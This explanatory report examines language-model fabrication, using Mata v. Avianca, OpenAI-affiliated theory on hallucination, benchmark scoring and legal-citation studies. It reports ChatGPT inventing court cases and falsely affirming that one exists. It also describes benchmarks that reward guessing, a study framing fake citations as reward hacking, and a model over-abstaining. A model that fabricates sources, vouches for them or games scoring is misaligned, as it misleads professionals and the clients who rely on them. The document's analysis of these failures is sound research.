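# What language models' errors in law and other professions show about their general reliability

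## What counts as fabrication and as general unreliability

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false statements that read like true ones. In professional work, these can do harm because people act on them. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal trial court in New York in June 2023. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes it as the first prominent case of a lawyer citing AI-invented legal authority in a brief.

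Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine.

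The lawyer's prompts in *Mata v. Avianca* are in a court exhibit. He first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it returned a general account of the law that cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and Judge Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks after the filing that they could not find most of the decisions. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, with judges' names and docket numbers. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was attributed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, whose clerk confirmed that the court had issued no such decision. The docket number belonged to a different case, and the volume and page number to yet another. Six of the decisions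 did not exist. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, he got the reply that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases.

Castel fined Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the filing a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel was punishing the lawyers' conduct more than the original mistake. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet, and his colleague had signed without reading any of the cases. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

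Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks the same version of ChatGPT a dosing question, or a bank analyst asks it to summarise a borrower's accounts. Whether *Mata* should worry them depends on what sort of error ChatGPT made in that case, and on how likely it is to make the same sort of error in other kinds of work.

### How a model answers, and what to call it when it is wrong

A language model is trained on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next. To produce text, it calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process does not include looking anything up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue on statistical grounds that such a system easily learns regular patterns, such as spelling, but not facts that occur only once in the training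 text. The citation for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, follows the pattern for a federal appeals decision, but the case does not exist.

A model that answers only from what it retained in training is answering closed-book, as ChatGPT did for Schwartz. With retrieval, software first finds documents or search results and gives them to the model to answer from. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) distinguishes three possible sources of the needed information: the user's prompt, the retrieved documents and the model's stored knowledge. When all three lack it, the model can still produce a fluent answer, and the user has no way to see that the answer is unsupported. Retrieval makes such gaps rarer but does not eliminate them, and it adds a new kind of error, since the model can misstate a document it was given. Legal research tools that use retrieval still make errors, as UNC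 Law Library points out.

The usual word for all this is hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements from a language model. Researchers disagree on the details. The term first meant text that was unfaithful to a source document, and later spread to false claims about the world. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the term for wrong answers given with no sign of doubt. By their definition, a model that responds "I don't know" or declines to answer is abstaining rather than hallucinating.

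Fabrication, a narrower category than hallucination, is output that presents something invented, such as a court case or a quotation, as real. In an earlier survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication" as the name for the whole phenomenon, but the narrow sense is more useful here because many false statements contain nothing invented.

The text of *Varghese* illustrates the difference. The case is itself an invented source. It misdescribes a real decision, *In re Rimstat*, by citing it on how bankruptcy halts other proceedings. *Rimstat* concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss that subject. *Varghese* also misquotes *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision, by attributing to it words that it does not contain. Finally, it assigns *In re PPI Enterprises*, a real Third Circuit decision, to the Second Circuit.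 *Varghese* also misdescribes what *PPI* is about, but naming the wrong court is, taken alone, an ordinary mistake that a clerk might make.

Invented sources and quotations are plainly fabrications, but misdescribed sources are harder to classify. If a model says that the court in a real case made a ruling it never made, the model has arguably invented the ruling, and a representative of Lexis told UNC Law Library that the company will label "a fictional holding" as one kind of hallucination. But a careless reader can also misstate a real ruling, and the two errors may look the same.

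Error counts depend on where these boundaries are drawn. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts legal citation errors into five types: cases that do not exist, names that do not match the reference, wrong page numbers, misquotations and misrepresented content. It counts only the first two when measuring how often models err, so it calls its rates a lower bound. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such material, counts ten fabricated cases in *Mata*, while Castel found six. The database probably includes four more nonexistent cases that *Varghese* cites.

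People produce fake citations too. Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation in a court file from 2009, and their checking software found several citation errors in briefs that predate these models. They say outright fabrication used to be rare. Still, a model's error rate is more informative when compared with the rate for people doing the same work.

### Four things "general" can mean

General unreliability is a tendency to err that extends beyond the setting where someone first noticed it. It could extend in more than one direction.

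A model's unreliability could be general in the sense that it holds across professional fields, such as law, medicine and finance. A model that invents appeals court decisions for a lawyer would then also invent clinical trials for a doctor.

Unreliability could extend across different kinds of task, such as recalling a source from memory, summarising a document, adding up a column of figures or writing a program. Even within Schwartz's session, the type of request made a difference. The response to his opening prompt contained no invented cases, though Castel faulted it on a point of law, and the invented cases appeared when Schwartz asked for cases.

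A fault could be general in the sense that it appears in models from different developers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and models from Meta and Anthropic did about as badly. Models from several developers had this fault, but not every model did. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably got 1.

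Finally, unreliability could hold across successive versions of one product. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. Early GPT-3.5 models, from the family that Schwartz had used, fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell as low as 1.23% for the GPT-4o releases of mid-2024 and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, so the rate for one version was a poor guide to the rate for later ones.

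A single incident, meaning one publicly reported case of a model's error causing trouble in real use, can be evidence of one kind of generality without being evidence of the others. If a doctor in February 2023 had asked the version of ChatGPT used in *Mata* for clinical trials of a treatment that nobody had ever tested, and had been given several, that incident and *Mata* together would be some evidence of a fault that crosses fields. They would be no evidence of whether ChatGPT could accurately summarise a patient's chart, whether a competitor's model would have made the same error, or whether the next release would make it. If every developer's model invented court cases and none invented clinical trials, the fault would be general across models but confined to law.

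The hospital and the bank differ from Schwartz's office in several of these respects. A hospital that buys a system today gets a later model than the one Schwartz used, perhaps from another company, and may well connect it to its own records. Anyone who draws conclusions about that system from *Mata* has to assume that the fault is general in all four senses.

### Not knowing, and answering anyway

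Two things went wrong when ChatGPT produced *Varghese*. It had no genuine decision to offer, and it made one up when it should have abstained. A genuine decision may not have existed, since Avianca's lawyers had told the court that Mata's side cited no existing authority for the bankruptcy argument.

How much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know can vary independently, as OpenAI showed in a published comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below, calculated from the other three, gives the guessing rate. This is the share of the questions a model does not get right that it answers wrongly instead of partly answering or abstaining.

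| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 99% |

The two models answered correctly about equally often, but one was wrong nearly three times as often as the other, almost entirely because it rarely abstained. Someone who looked only at the share of right answers would have picked the worse model for research.

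The formula comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which tests factual recall in law, health, business and other fields and calls the result the hallucination rate. The models with the best recall are still not the ones that guess least. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest guessing rate, at 4%.

This matters for the pharmacist and the analyst because one failure may affect more subjects than the other. What a model has retained depends on its training text, whose coverage is bound to be uneven. Famous Supreme Court cases appear often and unpublished state rulings hardly at all, and the same must be true of common and rare drugs. These gaps are limited to particular subjects, but the tendency to fill them with fabrications could belong to the model as a whole, and would then appear wherever there was a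 gap.

Some evidence suggests that whether a model answers is determined separately from what it answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model declines to answer by default. A signal for familiar names turns this default off, so the model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to answer about an unknown "Michael Batkin". If a name is familiar but the model has stored nothing else about the person, the default can be turned off by mistake, and the model then invents an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten fairly small models and found internal signals that separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. The models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen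 and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

The division between missing knowledge and answering anyway is not perfectly clean. If familiar names prompt a model to answer, a field full of half-familiar names, such as case law, might do so more often than others, and the tendency to answer anyway would also vary by field. A wrong answer also does not prove that the knowledge was missing. To check, Kim and colleagues suggest asking the same question in about ten different wordings. If any of them brings out the right answer, the model had the fact and failed to use it. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, the fact is probably absent or out of reach. *Mata* includes no such check and covers only one field.

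### Three views

People who accept the facts above still disagree about what they imply. Some think the errors come from a general fault, because models learn to produce plausible text and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. On this view, law is just where people first noticed the problem. Others think fabrication depends on the field and the question, so a model that invents obscure appeals decisions may be quite dependable on subjects that its training covered well.

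The remaining view is that the court decisions Charlotin has collected, 1,455 of them by May 2026, mostly reflect how people use these tools and how courts report that use. Lawyers have what Castel calls a "gatekeeping role", and a fake case reaches a judge only after a person has failed to catch it. It then enters the record only if someone notices it. Someone who holds this view can still believe that the models have a general fault, or one confined to certain fields, but will want other evidence for it.

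## The case that fabrication comes from a general fault

Developers build almost every chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and avoids confident falsehoods. People who trace *Varghese* to a general fault give two reasons, neither specific to law. They argue that pretraining produces false statements for statistical reasons, and that post-training leaves many of them in place because the usual tests reward guessing.

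Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang set out the fullest version of this argument in an OpenAI technical paper in September 2025, and revised it for *Nature* in April 2026. They prove a theorem for the part about pretraining and use only arithmetic for the part about post-training.

### From sorting statements to producing them

It is hard to work out directly how often a model will produce falsehoods, partly because one long answer can contain several vague claims. Kalai and colleagues first ask how well the model could sort valid statements from invalid ones, which is an easier question. They call this the Is-It-Valid problem and prove that a calibrated model that sorts badly must also produce errors.

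The proof starts with a large but finite set of plausible statements, such as every claim of the form "this person was born on this date". V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The proof assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. This is generous, since real training text contains many mistakes, but it rules out bad data as the cause of the errors the proof predicts. Half of the sorting test consists of valid statements, in the same proportions as in the kind of text the model learned from. The other half consists of errors, all equally common.

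Nobody has to teach the model to sort, because it already gives every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of the test that this rule gets wrong, and err for the probability that the model, when it produces a statement of its own, produces an error. Then:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

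The fraction |V|/|E| is usually small, because there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. For a person's birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the rule accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. It is a rough measure of miscalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance, and a calibrated model's probabilities match real text in the same way.

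The proof covers the two ways the rule can missort a statement. The first is to accept an error. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The second is to reject a valid statement. Suppose the rejected valid statements account for 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, it also gives about 30% of its probability to statements below the cut-off. Valid statements can account for very little of that 30%, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets 1/|E| or less. The rest goes to errors. The model therefore produces errors at least about twice as often as it missorts statements.

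A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training text doesn't include a certain person's date of birth, so the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. The cut-off is slightly higher, at 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the true one. The rule therefore gets the valid half of the test wrong, making err_iiv 1/2, and accepts nothing, making δ zero. The bound comes to 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model gives a wrong date 99.7% of the time. Spelling has regular patterns, so a good model sorts valid from invalid text almost perfectly and the bound is close to zero.

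The bound is worthless if δ is large, but pretraining tends to keep δ small. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. If the statements above the cut-off had too much or too little probability in total, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would lower the penalty. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will have done so by the time training settles. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4 fit this explanation. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made it less so.

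The bound has to allow for models that never err, because such models exist. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, checks the bound against some extreme cases. A perfect model has no errors, no miscalibration and an almost perfect sorting score. A model that always outputs "I don't know" also makes no errors. It sorts very badly, but the bound still holds because the model's miscalibration, δ, is close to 1. A model can therefore avoid errors on facts it has no way to learn only by being badly calibrated, which pretraining works against.

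### Facts that the training text gives once

The bound does not identify which facts a model will fail to sort, but Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already discussed one important kind. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. Nothing else in the training text settles whether this is true. They call such facts arbitrary and contrast them with systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follow from rules that a model can learn. They see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

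A method devised by Alan Turing can be used to estimate how many arbitrary facts a model has missed. It takes the share of things seen exactly once as an estimate of the share not seen at all. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net. The method estimates that the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species she has not caught yet.

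The same reasoning applies to text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new. A calibrated model has to give about that much of its probability to birthday claims it has never seen. It can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false ones. The base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should hardly ever get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats capitals constantly.

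Kalai and Vempala's version left out prompts and the option of abstaining. The later paper adds both, and proves that with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question c, and "min" is the smallest such number across questions. A companion result shows that some calibrated model has an error rate barely above sr, so for calibrated models the singleton rate is both a floor and close to the best achievable error rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that when Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training data was novel in simulations, the hallucination rate changed as Kalai and Vempala's theory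 predicted.

With a million training examples, the term with N in it is about 12 percentage points, enough to cancel out a small singleton rate. With a billion, it falls to about half a point.

### The same cause in two invented fields

Imagine two fields, bridge inspection and parish history. Bridge inspection manuals repeat the same figures, so only 2% of the statements in the training text appear only once. In parish history the share is 30%, because many events appear in one local newsletter and nowhere else. Each field has a billion training examples, and every question has tens of thousands of plausible wrong answers. Assume also that users ask about facts in proportion to how often such texts mention them, and that the model answers correctly wherever it has no gap in its knowledge.

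| | Bridge inspection | Parish history |
|---|---|---|
| One-offs among training statements | 2% | 30% |
| Lowest error rate the bound allows a calibrated base model | about 1.5% | about 29.5% |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 questions at a guessing rate of 100% | about 20 | about 300 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 questions at a guessing rate of 10% | about 2 | about 30 |

The parish historian encounters fifteen times as many errors as the bridge inspector, though both use the same model and face the same fault. If post-training cut the guessing rate from 100% to 10%, both would encounter a tenth as many errors, and the ratio would not change.

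A general cause need not produce fabrications at the same rate everywhere, and Kalai and Vempala say that different types of fact should have different rates. The view is therefore consistent with models doing much better in some fields than in others. But it is also harder to test, because almost any pattern of rates would fit it unless someone counts how often the training text gives the facts in each field and compares the errors with that count.

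The once-seen result fits citations poorly. Kalai and Vempala mention the fine in *Mata* in their introduction, yet they conclude that their theorem gives no reason for models to invent references to books and articles. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so most titles appear repeatedly, on CVs, in indexes and in other people's footnotes. The singleton rate for references ought therefore to be low. Kalai and colleagues concede the point in *Nature* and suggest that the model itself is the cause, because a neural network that has to store traces of all its training text is a less reliable record of titles than a database built from the same text.

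Kalai and colleagues call this a poor-model error. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the earlier "she" or "he" is too far back. On that pair of sentences it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Today's models use much more of the preceding text, but they process it in chunks of several letters. Kalai and colleagues think this is why some of them miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

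OpenAI's paper also lists other causes of error, including questions that differ greatly from the training text and mistakes that the model copies from that text. Its main bound covers anything that a calibrated model cannot sort, whatever the reason. The "general fault" is therefore several causes with the same consequence, and the prediction from singleton rates applies to only one of them. Case law probably falls between facts that are repeated often and facts that appear once, because lawyers cite a leading appeals decision many times, while a routine trial ruling may appear in a single document.

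More training text might not have helped in *Mata*, because there may have been no genuine decision to find. If there was none, the only valid reply was to abstain, and developers have to teach a model to do that in post-training.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Everyone in this debate agrees that post-training reduces hallucination, but much remains. Kalai and colleagues attribute what remains to how developers score the tests they use to compare models.

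Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever its answer has any chance of being right. If a model answers 1,000 questions with a 10% chance of being right on each, it will score about 100 points and make about 900 false statements. A model that abstains on all of them will make no false statements but score zero.

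The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a model ought to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold t, each error should lose it t/(1−t) points. With one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining, an answer that has probability c of being right has an expected score of c − (1−c)·t/(1−t). This score is positive when c is above t and negative when c is below it.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 10% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
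|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

OpenAI's paper prints the third penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. The idea dates back to at least 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out the underlying rule. Some university entrance exams in India also deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to.

Few of the tests that developers advertise do anything similar. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten prominent ones in 2025, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model mark replies to real users' requests out of ten. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a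 fabrication. Retrieval does not change the incentive, since a model can still improve its score by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring by accuracy could discourage developers from using a simple safeguard against errors. Four models that were among the leading ones at the time answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether their two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The safeguard cut errors in all four, but it also cut right answers. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 71% to 61%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the version without the safeguard, which made more false statements. With one point off for each error, the versions with the safeguard ranked higher, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 points per question to 0.28.

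This shows that the incentive exists, but not that developers followed it. For that, Kalai and colleagues rely on the general observation that developers use scores to choose data and methods throughout development. OpenAI evidently did not always follow the incentive, since it released the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini even though o4-mini had scored slightly higher on accuracy.

The scoring can also change how a single model answers. Without a scoring instruction, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. With an added instruction that abstaining would score zero, it abstained on 1.5% and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The instruction more than tripled the model's errors, even though its stored knowledge was the same.

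### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Kalai and Vempala's result applies to calibrated models, which in practice means base models. They warn in their introduction against reading their title as proof that every language model must hallucinate. OpenAI's paper gives a counterexample to that claim that anyone could build, a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, though it would be of limited use.

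In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. In one of several arguments, they list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second, and so on, which makes every model wrong about at least one question. Another argument uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer it for every program, so any model that tries must fail on infinitely many.

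Both arguments count an abstention as a failure. In the halting proof the model may output only yes or no, and Mohsin and colleagues write elsewhere that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". The arguments show that no model can be right about everything. OpenAI agrees, and its article says accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine. But OpenAI replies that fabrication is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining need not take a very capable model, it adds, since a small model that can't read Māori can decline to answer a Māori question, whereas one that can read a little has to judge how reliable its answer would be. The hospital pharmacist can put up with a system that sometimes has no answer, but one that invents a dose is dangerous, so proofs that treat the two as equivalent are of little use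 to her.

In Kalai and Vempala's framework, calibration forces a base model to hallucinate. But Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training text will very probably hallucinate even if it is uncalibrated, and that more training text alone does not prevent this.

The result depends on the framework's assumptions. A statement counts as true if it belongs to the source of the training text, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These assumptions exclude reasoning, but a model that has learned arithmetic can produce a correct sum that nobody has ever written down, and a model with retrieval can look up a case. For arbitrary facts that a model must state without looking them up, however, Das and Srivastava show that cleverer guessing is not enough and that the model has to stick to what it read or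 abstain.

### Whether different scoring would fix it

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, a practice they call an open rubric. They would do this in the mainstream tests instead of adding more specialist ones. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation. Horokh and Rizzo's notes give the example of a wrong birthday, which usually matters little but can cause harm in a hospital that needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. If the prompt states the rule, a model can in principle guess when the penalty is small and abstain when it is large.

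Their trial on the same four models gave partial support. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and the double-answer safeguard now improved the score at every penalty, including zero. But the models remained overconfident even with the rule stated. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

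Smaller models respond even less to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but it had far less effect than the added line. With that line, the rate changed by less than one percentage point, and without it the models abstained slightly less. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o was too cautious, abstaining on 47% of questions when the instructions set the threshold at only 10% confidence.

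That is a problem for the incentive story if it means that models weigh up the scoring and act on it. It is less of a problem for Kalai and colleagues' actual proposal that developers should select and train models on better scores over time. Models seem to have a sense of their own confidence that such training could use. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence in an answer predicted whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor.

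The first attempts at such training have been disappointing, though they were small. Moon trained one model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a laxer threshold it had not seen in training, where it should have answered more. Telling it to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model for right answers and penalized it for wrong ones, using 504 training questions and a single machine. They found no consistent gain. A large developer could do far more, so these results are weak evidence about what full-scale post-training could achieve.

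Some public tests have already changed their scoring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists two that take abstentions into account, AA-Omniscience and FACTS. It also warns against crediting refusals of dangerous requests in the same way, since these don't show whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to estimate whether each answer was right, and released only answers that scored above a cut-off. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the system answered 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the model's own confidence, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. On a different set, NQ-Open, the same component scored worse than abstaining on every question. Moon found a similar problem with a simpler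 filter. After being tuned on TriviaQA, it let too many errors through on PopQA, another set of short factual questions, even though the underlying models had not changed.

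## The case that fabrication depends on the field and the question

People who think *Mata* is mainly about law expect a model's reliability to vary with the questions, as the reliability of Moon's filter did. They think ChatGPT invented *Varghese* because Schwartz asked for something unusually easy to fake and hard to remember. Much professional work is different. A bank analyst who wants a summary of a borrower's accounts gives the model those accounts, and a pharmacist's question about a common drug has an answer that many texts repeat.

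### Why case citations might be special

American case citations have a rigid format. The citation for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes federal appeals decisions. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin argues that legal citations and arguments always follow the same format, so an AI can easily produce fakes that fit it. He adds that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to spot a fake is to check it. The second point better explains why lawyers miss fakes than why models produce them.

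A citation also has to be exact. A summary that gets a sales figure slightly wrong may still be useful, but changing one digit of a citation makes it point to another case or to nothing. A model with approximate knowledge will therefore do worse on citations than on work that tolerates small errors.

This applies to whether a source exists, but not to whether it supports the claim. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A real rule gives 30 days, but another part of it gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day rule would pass a check for fake citations but still get the deadline wrong. Citation format does not explain that kind of error, which could occur in any field whose rules have exceptions.

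Law also varies by place and time, so a model has to distinguish many similar rules. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), an article about legal research tools, presents this as a difficulty peculiar to law, because a document can closely match a question and still come from the wrong jurisdiction or period. One tool described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as good law after the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. Users also may not mention where they live. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that a model's guess about the jurisdiction depends on the language of the question and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent.

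Changes in the law over time may have only a modest effect on models' performance. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts and found that about half cite law that has since changed. When they gave 13 models the current text of amended sections instead of the text in force when the court ruled, scores fell by only 0.25 points out of 10. Lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle because only five of the openly available models on their leaderboard could recall any Thai law without a search tool.

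### Asking for citations

If the format matters, a request for citations should produce more fabrication than other requests. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this on twelve openly available models, none of them a leading commercial one. Each model answered 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research, under four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

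| Prompt | Law | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.9% | 38.7% | 43.5% |
| Asks for at least two citations | 53.7% | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| Asks for a long, detailed answer | 22.2% | 45.3% | 43.9% |
| Says that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing | 7.7% | 11.3% | 14.5% |

Law had the lowest fabrication rate until the prompt asked for citations, which tripled it. Asking for a long answer had much less effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. These results support the idea that fabrication depends on the question. They fit less well with the idea that law is special, because scientific and medical references also have fixed formats, and the models fabricated those at least as often in most conditions.

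The figures for law are also the least certain. The checking software could not classify 9.4% of the legal citations, compared with about 0.1% in the other two fields, and Naboulsi did not count the unclassified citations as fabricated. The prompt asked for "academic citations" even on legal questions, which may have encouraged the models to invent some. In a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand, the software was right about 72% of the time.

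### Errors by court, place and prominence

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, studied how errors vary within American case law. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all without access to outside sources. Developers have since replaced all four, and newer models fabricate far fewer legal citations than GPT-3.5 did, so the error rates are out of date, though the pattern of variation may have lasted longer.

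Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts, where trials take place. They sampled evenly across years and, for the lower courts, across regions. They then asked the models more than 800,000 questions of 14 kinds. The easiest asked whether a case was real, which court had decided it or who had written the opinion. Harder ones asked for a quotation or whether the court had affirmed the ruling below, and the hardest asked for details such as the facts or the central holding.

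"Large Legal Fictions" checked language models' answers to nine kinds of legal question against existing databases. No database held the answers to another five kinds, so the researchers asked each model the same question twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was wrong. This method misses mistakes that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate. For example, GPT-4 contradicted itself on just 8% of questions about what happened after a Supreme Court decision because it tended to say that the litigation had ended there, although the Court sends many cases back to lower courts.

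On questions whose answers could be checked against a database, the models gave false answers from 58% of the time (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2). Every question concerned a real case, and many of the errors were ordinary ones, such as naming the wrong judge, so these figures do not measure fabrication. They also do not show how often a lawyer would have received a false answer, since lawyers do not choose cases at random from two centuries of decisions.

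Dahl and colleagues report that errors became more common further down the court hierarchy. GPT-4's results on individual questions are more mixed:

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What is a quotation from it? | 85% | 64% | 74% |
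| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The steep rise in the first row is partly due to how the question was asked. The prompt included the case's citation, which shows when a decision is the Supreme Court's but leaves 13 possible appeals courts or 94 possible district courts. The results on holdings are better evidence that GPT-4 had learned less about the lower courts, though it did no worse on district courts than on appeals courts.

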